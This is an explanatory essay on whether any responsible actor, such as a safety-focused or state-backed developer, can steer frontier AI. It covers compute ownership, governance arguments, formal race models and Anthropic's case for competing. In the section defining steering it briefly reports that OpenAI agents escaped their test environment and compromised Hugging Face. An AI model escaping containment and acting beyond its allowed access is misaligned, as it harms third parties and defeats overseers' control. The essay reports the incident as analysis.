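# Whether a safety-focused or state-backed developer can change the course of frontier AI

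## The argument that no responsible actor is steering frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains models at or near the frontier. Few organisations can do this, because it takes very large amounts of compute, or computing power from specialised chips.

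Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. According to the institute's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also from Epoch AI, concludes that most of this compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The big cloud companies can therefore influence who is able to train a frontier model, even where they train none themselves.

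The order at the top changes quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines a range of tests into a single index. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later it ranked fourth, behind Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in that order, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and trailed by 12 points in October. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates the gap in cyber capabilities at six or seven months.

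People who worry about where this competition leads have tended to place their hopes in two kinds of developer, either of which might in principle change what the others do. A safety-focused developer is one whose stated founding purpose is to make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic is the best-known example. A state-backed developer is one that a government owns, directs or mainly funds.

### What it means to steer

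The trajectory of frontier AI is how fast capabilities advance, what kinds of systems developers build, what safety practices they follow, and who controls the models. Steering means deliberately changing that trajectory from what it would otherwise have been.

That definition depends mainly on the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A developer that adds a safeguard its rivals were about to add anyway has behaved well but has not steered. A chip shortage that slows everyone down isn't steering either, because nobody intended the slowdown. A developer can also change its own course without changing the trajectory of frontier AI. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Weeks later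 it released GPT-6 Astra. The pause counts as steering only if it made frontier models as a whole arrive later or safer, which is very hard to establish from outside.

### The premises

The argument that nobody responsible is steering runs roughly as follows.

1. Steering frontier AI responsibly takes money, legal standing (a recognised right to act in a matter, which a charter, statute, contract or treaty gives), authority (the power to make other organisations comply) and accountability to the public.
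2. Frontier developers have the money, but no public has given them a mandate, and they cannot command their rivals.
3. Governments have the authority, but lack the technical capacity or the will to use it.
4. Public safety institutes and charities have the purpose, but neither the money nor the power.
5. So no actor combines what responsible steering takes, and nobody responsible is steering.

Changing the course of AI takes resources and some influence over other organisations, but it does not strictly require accountability. A company that bullied its rivals into slowing down would have changed AI's course without being accountable to anyone. Accountability matters to the argument because its conclusion is about a responsible actor, meaning one that the people affected can question and, if necessary, remove.

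The premise about companies is the easiest to support. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, private companies outside China's state-directed labs make the most consequential decisions about AI, behind closed doors and largely without regulation. They have the money to do so. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. But the companies lack a mandate. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer want technology companies to take part when states make the rules, yet they concede in *The AI power paradox* that the legitimacy of such companies may not come from democracy or a social contract. One company also cannot bind another. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, records that in September 2026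 the leaders of the largest frontier developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

The argument is harder to make about governments. Chatham House holds that they lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to examine proprietary models or compel disclosure, but the point about legal authority is too sweeping. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order led Anthropic to suspend access for every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that US state or federal institutions could act on most issues without much difficulty if there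 were real political momentum in the country to change AI development.

So for the United States, at least, the premise rests mainly on the government's lack of will to steer frontier AI, for which the evidence is fairly good. Bills on frontier AI have repeatedly stalled in congressional committees, and the administration's policy framework discourages Congress from overseeing frontier development while overriding the states that try, according to an article in Just Security. According to the same article, a government that declines to regulate the most powerful developers still needs their products, and so depends on companies it may be quarrelling with. But a lack of will supports the premise less securely than a lack of power would, because a single election or crisis can end it.

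Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) is among the best-funded bodies dedicated solely to safety. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to it over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major developers spend in a week. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but the UN works by consensus and generally cannot override its members. Charities can publish and try to persuade, but developers are free to ignore them.

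The table sets the main actors against the four requirements. The entries are judgements, and several of them are open to dispute.

| Actor | Money and compute | Legal standing | Authority over developers | Accountability to the public | What else is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Large | Over their own models | None over rivals | Mainly to owners and customers | A public mandate |
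| Cloud companies | Largest holdings of chips | By contract with the developers they supply | Indirect, through supply | Mainly to shareholders | A safety purpose |
| US government | Large | Yes | Yes, over American companies | To American voters | Will; some technical capacity |
| Chinese government | Large budget, small share of chips | Yes | Yes, over Chinese companies | Weak | Independent checks on the state |
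| European Union | Public funds, little frontier development | Yes, by statute | Partial, through access to its market | To European voters, partly indirectly | Industrial leverage |
| United Nations bodies | Small | By treaty or resolution | None | Through member states | Enforcement; speed |
| Public safety institutes | Small | Varies by country | Little or none | Through ministers | Full access to models |
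| Charities and think tanks | Small | None in particular | None | To donors | Power of any kind |

The US government comes closest to meeting all the criteria in the table, but it is accountable to Americans, and the premises don't specify who "the public" is. The June order excluded foreigners by nationality, and Chan reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, concluded from the episode that countries such as his needed to "build out and diversify". If "the public" means everyone whom frontier AI affects, no actor in the table is accountable to it, and perhaps none could be. If it means a national electorate, the argument depends on whether the US government will use the power it has.

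### Who has argued it

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, makes a short version of this argument in "The Tragedy of AI Governance", which Just Security published while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. He argues that the parties best placed to regulate AI are the least inclined to do so, and that those who most want it regulated have the least power to bring that about. He gives three causes. First, power has moved from public to private hands, in research as well as in products. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Second, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. Third, international institutions handle collective problems badly, as the climate crisis has shown.

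States also hesitate for a reason that Chesterman takes from David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology half a century ago. When a technology is new, a government can control it cheaply but does not yet know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time it knows enough, control has become slow and expensive.

This is narrower than the argument in the numbered premises. Chesterman says that countries have the tools to regulate but must choose between driving innovation away and exposing their people to harm. His account, unlike the table, also explains why the gaps persist. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, restates the mismatch with users in place of states. Users have an interest in restraint but lack leverage, and the companies that have it have no interest in restraint that would limit their profits.

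Part of that January argument is now out of date. By September, Axios reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. People with leverage were now professing the interest. The mismatch between leverage and interest may have begun to close, or such statements may just be easy to make while everyone waits for somebody else to act. The second reading is closer to Chesterman's original essay, where he suggests that large companies call for regulation partly in the hope that friendly rules will consolidate their position and raise competitors' costs.

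In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, makes a parallel argument about states alone. He argues that regulation can serve human rights only if the regulator has reach over the main developers, technological power within its jurisdiction, and a firm commitment to rights. China has the reach and much of the technology, but it subordinates rights to party control. The United States has the technology but not the governance. The EU is the most serious about rights but builds very few of the systems it regulates. Each meets at most two of the three requirements, which Risse calls a political condition that could change, not a logical impossibility.

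McKee argues that control is also missing inside organisations, where people give it away to AI one delegation at a time and nobody is in a position to say no. For McKee, control requires a person who can spot serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and reverse the decision, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. Alais makes a related complaint about the safeguards in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. Alais describes as "improvisation" an arrangement in which the safeguards exist because two chief executives negotiated separate deals, with no common framework or independent check.

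The former White House adviser Ben Rhodes describes the situation as a circle of excuses. Companies say that only the government can slow them, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both point to China. But his essay *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes 2026) has the subtitle "On the myth that we can do nothing". One can agree that no responsible actor is steering AI and still hold that this is only a matter of choice.

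The most quoted statement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He added that technologists know a good deal about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he later said no single lab should be making the decisions. These remarks support the premise that companies lack a mandate, but Altman did not claim that nobody is steering, and listeners interpreted them in different ways. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) said he sounded like someone prepared to govern if the nations did not. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*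 (2026) reported that the lunch at which the executives spoke produced no binding outcome.

### Objections

A critic can accept every row of the table and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on one actor having to meet all four requirements. Brookings gives two examples from finance in which no single body supplies the expertise, the standard and the penalty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted in the financial markets. National regulators enforce Basel III, the capital rules for banks that followed the 2008 crisis. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to be similarly fragmented, and asks how policymakers might reconcile several overlapping arrangements. States and companies also do not always gain power at each other's expense. Singh and Reuel, in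 *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe relations in which each can strengthen the other.

McKee's historical evidence points the same way. Of fifty older control mechanisms, almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If so, an actor need not hold all four requirements in order to start something. (A sample of mechanisms that took hold cannot reveal how many such rules died with the party that adopted them.)

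The reply is that joint steering has worked where somebody could punish defection, and that frontier AI mostly lacks such enforcement. Brookings itself insists on enforcement, on the grounds that a standard with voluntary compliance is only a suggestion. Chatham House finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. The accord that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026 gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. The objection therefore seriously weakens the argument's logic but casts less doubt on its factual claims. The first premise would be sounder if it required the four things to be combined in one actor or in one arrangement that can enforce its rules.

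Others think it is good that no one is steering frontier AI. An organisation with money, legal authority and the power to compel every developer would control what may be the most important technology of the century, and nothing guarantees that it would use that control well. Risse's account of China illustrates how regulation becomes a means of repression when a state has reach and capability but no commitment to rights. The worry is greatest with a single national project.

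But having nobody in charge of frontier AI does not disperse power over it, because a handful of companies already hold that power. Brookings calls them the "sovereigns of intelligence". Chesterman compares them with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century had its own army and controlled half of global trade. In 1858 Britain took over the Company's territories and armies and put them under a minister who answered to Parliament. The comparison also supports the objection to putting one actor in charge, since the people of India could not vote for that Parliament. McKee's definition of control offers a better answer. It requires someone able to stop a system and reverse a decision. A power to stop is much smaller than a power to direct, and separate bodies can hold it. The objection has much less force against several bodies with a veto, each answerable to somebody, than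 against a single commander of AI development, though a veto can also be used to protect a favoured developer from competition.

Perhaps the most natural response is that the companies are plainly steering. They choose what to train, when to release it and with what safeguards. Increasingly, they also draft the rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, modeled on the American brokerage industry's regulator. Altman prefers an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that critics fear either scheme would entrench the largest firms, which already have the lawyers and staff to get through certification. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argues that the immediate danger is that the people who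 build AI will decide how it is governed.

Defenders of the argument reply that a company can control its own models without steering AI, because its choices may change little if a rival would fill any gap it left. The companies' leaders make the same point when they say that none of them can slow down alone. That claim deserves some suspicion because it excuses the people who make it, and it is least convincing for aspects of AI's course other than pace. A developer that held back from racing might well lose its place, but it is less obvious that competition dictates every safety practice or who sits on the bodies that set the rules. The objection also addresses only half of the conclusion. If five companies together do set the course of AI, the problem is that nobody outside them can hold them to account for it, and "no one is steering" is the wrong way to describe that problem.

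### What would refute it

The argument is a claim about the present that evidence could overturn. The clearest counterevidence would be a case in which a frontier developer delayed or changed a model against its commercial interest because an accountable body required it, while its rivals either faced the same requirement or chose not to take advantage. If a safety practice spread from one developer to the rest, and they would not have adopted it otherwise, that would show that a company can steer without authority, but not that it has a public mandate to do so. McKee's standard for a credible answer is useful here because anyone can check whether an answer meets it. The standard requires a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested.

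August (2026) suggests in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that slowing the race may be impossible, but that oversight is possible if it doesn't need the industry's permission. If so, the argument could be right about the pace of development but wrong about safety practices or control.

The June order against Anthropic is the closest to a counterexample so far. An elected government ordered a stop, and it took effect at once. The order's effect on the pace of frontier AI is hard to see, because it was temporary, did not rest on any published safety standard, and Anthropic's next models were at the top of the rankings by November. But for a while a government decided who in the world could use Anthropic's most capable models, and control is one of the four parts of the trajectory.

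## What happens to the race when one careful developer joins or stops

The heads of the largest frontier developers say that none of them could slow down alone. How right they are depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. If that developer stops, its rivals keep going, and the frontier moves again once the second-placed developer catches up. Stopping therefore delays frontier AI by no more than the leader's lead, which is the time the second-placed developer needs to reach the leader's present capability.

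The exception is when the rivals were relying on the leader. One developer's work can speed up the others through published methods, staff who change jobs and products that competitors can study. Economists call this a spillover, and it shrinks when the leader stops.

### Leads, stops and spillovers

If developer A is two months ahead of developer B, both advance at the same speed, and A stops for twelve months, B catches up after two months and leads from then on. At the end of the year, B is where A would have been after ten months, so the frontier is two months behind where it would have been if A had not stopped. A is now ten months behind B.

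Now suppose B relied on A's work and runs 20% slower without it. In twelve months, B makes 9.6 months of progress. It started two months behind A, so it finishes 7.6 months beyond the point where A stopped, and the frontier is 4.4 months behind schedule. In general, the delay is L + rT, up to a maximum of T, where L is the lead, T is the length of the stop and r is the share of speed that rivals lose.

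The share r could also be negative. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, the cloud companies that supply their chips could rent those chips to a rival. Customers and researchers would move to rivals too. If these shifts made B 10% faster, A's year-long stop would delay the frontier by only 0.8 months. If they made B more than about 17% faster, the frontier would arrive sooner than if A had continued.

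A could cause the same two-month delay without stopping, by running at five-sixths of its full speed for the year. It would then finish level with B instead of ten months behind. A developer in second or third place has no lead to give up, so stopping would delay the frontier only by depriving the leader of spillovers.

Joining the race has the opposite effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new developer makes its rivals 5% faster for 24 months, by publishing ideas or by making investors keener. The frontier then arrives 1.2 months early. The newcomer will find it hard to undo this later. If it builds up a two-month lead and then stops, the frontier falls back only to its rivals' level, which is 1.2 months further on than it would have been without the newcomer. A safety-focused developer therefore can't usually justify joining by the delay it might later cause. The benefit of its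 lead is that, for two months, a careful developer controls the most capable model and its researchers can study that model before any rival has one like it.

### How long leads last

Leads at the top now look shorter than the two months in the example. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index on 27 October, but OpenAI and Google both overtook it within three weeks. Judging by released models, Anthropic would have delayed the public frontier by less than three weeks if it had stopped that day.

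Released models are only a rough guide to who is ahead, though. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 during those three weeks, and its researchers must have had most of that model working while Opus 5.5 still ranked first. A single index also averages over skills in which different developers lead.

The gap to the best Chinese open-weight models is wider. Epoch AI estimates that they lag by six or seven months in cyber capabilities. If the same lag held for capabilities in general, and every American developer stopped for a year while the Chinese ones kept their speed, the frontier would be delayed by about half a year. If only one American developer stopped, the delay would be a few weeks.

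Chinese developers might not keep up their pace, because some of it may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

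This is in effect a dispute about the size of r. Distillation helps a follower approach a stronger model but helps it much less in passing one. If the official is right, Chinese developers would slow sharply once they caught up with American models that were no longer improving. If the other two are right, those developers would continue at close to their present speed. Either way, a leader that stopped training new models but kept selling its old one would still help its rivals catch up.

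### Racing to the Precipice

The discussion so far has considered only the date of arrival, but competition may also change how carefully each developer works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

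A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth only (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), where the gain equals the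 loss, or complete safety if μ is at least en.

Extra teams are dangerous because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. In a crowded race it seldom expects to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer safety precautions than stronger ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at complete safety.

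When every capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake by setting its own just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal at s = Δ/e, where the second team stops trying to overtake. The leader's safety level is therefore proportional to its lead. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

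The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a leader that can see a rival just behind knows that cutting corners would help it, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it would. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

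The rule about extra teams also has an exception, because more teams can make the race safer when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

In the table, the risk falls by between 6 and 10 percentage points when one of five teams leaves. But all the teams in the model have the same motives, so the one that leaves is no more careful than those that remain. The model is therefore evidence that fewer racers would be better, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the most careful one should leave first.

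These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on four assumptions: there is a single winner, the developer with the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Frontier AI has had no single winner so far, and several companies sell models of similar strength. The claim that developers take more risks when a rival is close is more plausible than any particular percentage.

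There is a little experimental evidence on how position in a race affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' safety choices depended on their position, their opponent's behaviour and who gained momentum in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. The race was also short, and players put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm other people.

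### Luck, frustrated laggards and shared safety research

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but added luck. In a two-state race, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is its advantage in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time. If m is 10, it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

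More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, it is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up the race. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about knowing too much therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the best score always wins.

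Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

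They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less both states spend on safety, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to frontier AI, where the second and third developers also release their models. It is also less favourable to a careful leader, because its precautions don't make a rival's model safe.

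A long lead may even prompt the trailing developer to deploy an unsafe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can either deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes the risk of deploying an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is weaker, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A larger lead can therefore increase the danger, whereas in the 2013 model it always reduces the danger when capabilities are public. The results differ because the laggard in this model can deploy first, without waiting for the leader to finish.

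A careful developer that gives its safety research away may still not avoid these problems, according to a model by Trager, Emery-Xu and others presented in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Suppose every company learns of a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at every level of performance. Each company can now build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If its rivals do so, it has a strong reason to follow, and competition can erase the whole gain in safety. Drivers who take more risks because they have seat belts also lose part of the benefit, but they are not usually under pressure to keep up with each other.

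The result changes if companies are already pushing performance about as far as it will go. They then have little to gain by trading the added safety for more power, so the breakthrough makes everyone safer. Oddly, shared safety research most reliably reduces risk in this model when the companies care least about safety. A breakthrough could in theory raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

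In the model, every company adopts the new technique. In reality, a technique that slows development or raises costs may appeal only to developers who were already careful, and they would then fall further behind. The most promising techniques to share are cheap ones that rivals have their own reasons to adopt, although these are also the most likely to speed up everyone's products. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more conditional deal, in which a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both sides have an interest in keeping to the deal.

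### The case for a safety-focused developer at the frontier

Anthropic's argument for taking part in the race starts with safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

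The essay acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said at the time that it generally did not publish work on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research, and began deploying it after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

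*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the argument. It describes Anthropic's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also argues that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The 2026 case therefore relies openly on influence and market position as well as access to large models.

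One can write the bet as a sum:

*Net benefit = (chance of leading when it matters × risk avoided by leading) + influence on others − harm of acceleration*

The net effect of a careful developer joining the race is sensitive to its chance of leading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the developer has a 25% chance of leading at the critical time, and its leading would cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 2 points. If its influence on others cuts the risk by another 1 point and the acceleration it causes adds 2 points, joining reduces the risk by 1 point overall. If its chance of leading is only 10%, joining raises the risk by 0.2 points.

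Anthropic's chance of leading is better than it was in 2023, since its models have topped the main index more than once in the autumn of 2026. But several companies have been taking first place from one another within weeks, so none can count on being ahead at a particular moment. The risk avoided also depends on the length of the lead. A leader three weeks ahead can run some extra tests but probably can't solve a hard problem in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This fits both race models with public capabilities, in which a leader with a close rival chooses less safety than it would like.

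Critics focus most on the harm of acceleration. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that these researchers had sped up AI development from the beginning, on flawed safety grounds.

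Anthropic's own history offers some evidence that a careful developer can speed up the race. Several of its founders helped to work out scaling laws in 2019, which describe how AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, and the same team led the training of GPT-3. Other researchers might well have done both soon afterwards, so the acceleration is smaller than the importance of the work would suggest, though probably not zero.

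Safety work is often hard to separate from work that accelerates AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic maintains that developing the technique was safety research, because later safety techniques built on it. The work can be both safety research and acceleration, and the model of shared safety research suggests why the commercial benefit might cancel some of the gain in safety.

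Acceleration also does harm beyond making advanced AI arrive sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every party puts enormous value on being first would take time and resources away from alignment and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

Anthropic's bet depends heavily on the premise that "powerful AI is coming regardless." Someone may well build it whatever Anthropic does, but a successful competitor may change when it arrives. The same better models and higher revenue that raise Anthropic's chance of leading also push its rivals to go faster and attract more money to the race.

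Staying slightly behind the leader would avoid part of this problem. A developer that always released the second-best model would not move the frontier directly, and its researchers could still study models almost as capable as the best. It would give up the first term of the sum and some influence in exchange for less acceleration. This seems reasonable if leads are too short to be useful, but it is a poor choice if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive.

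Anthropic appears to be preparing for the second possibility. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October 2026 filing to go public as showing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that's right, commercial pressure is pushing even a safety-focused developer towards the kind of race that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found most dangerous.

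### Whether a frontier company should shut down

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction argue instead that a frontier company should close and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. They consider the direct delay almost irrelevant. In their view, giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would show governments that the company meant what it said, and might convince other developers that a joint slowdown was possible.

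The usual argument is that if one careful developer stopped, the others would carry on. Anthropic makes this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on its models to their capabilities. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. In the later version, Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers matters more. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

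The reply is right about direct delay, given how short leads now are. It is less convincing about who would set the pace, because the second-placed developer would do that, and it may not have the weakest protections. If it is nearly as careful as the company that stops, the change of leader does little harm. The reply is strongest when a careful developer is well ahead of a reckless one, but the careful developer could then also slow down for longest without losing its lead.

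A developer that stopped training larger models could still do some safety research. It could study the models it already had or seek access to its rivals' models, and it could put its whole budget into safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, which would pay for a great deal of research, although it has also committed about $800 billion to computing. The four reasons from 2023 still apply to future models, so the research would gradually become less relevant, at a rate that depends on how fast the remaining developers moved.

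Nobody can estimate well how a shutdown would affect governments and rivals, because no leading developer has shut down on these grounds. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a careful developer reduces the risk by 1 percentage point by staying in the race, and that binding rules for all developers would reduce it by 10 points. Shutting down would then be the better choice if it raised the chance of such rules by more than 10 percentage points. People who expect politicians to treat the closure as an emergency will find this easy to believe. But many people might see only the end of an unprofitable bet, or an eccentric company making way for more serious ones, and the other developers would have an incentive to encourage that view.

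The answer could also differ between joining the race and leaving it. Closing Anthropic now would not undo whatever acceleration it caused by joining. Someone can therefore consistently think that founding the company was a mistake and that closing it today would be another. The decision to close now depends on the acceleration still to come, which may be larger than all of it so far if AI systems start to do most of the research.

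In its 2023 essay, Anthropic described circumstances in which it would change course. If safety proved unsolvable, the company's role would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were nearly that hard, this might mean halting AI progress while safety research continued. Anthropic also warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. By late 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading, it was telling investors that it would not pace the frontier on its own and that most of the measures involved would have to apply across the industry.

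## How one developer's practices spread to others

A developer that stops can delay the frontier by little more than its lead, but it may still change how its rivals work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

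Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for few researchers. Recruits can probably talk a company into a practice that costs it little, but they would struggle to talk it out of a profitable launch. Amodei admits that Anthropic also influences rivals more when it leads, so gaining that influence involves some acceleration of AI development.

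### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties a developer's safeguards to the capabilities its models reach. Anthropic promised, for example, that if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, it would add stricter defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels for later. It also promised to stop training more powerful models if its models outgrew its safeguards, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts.

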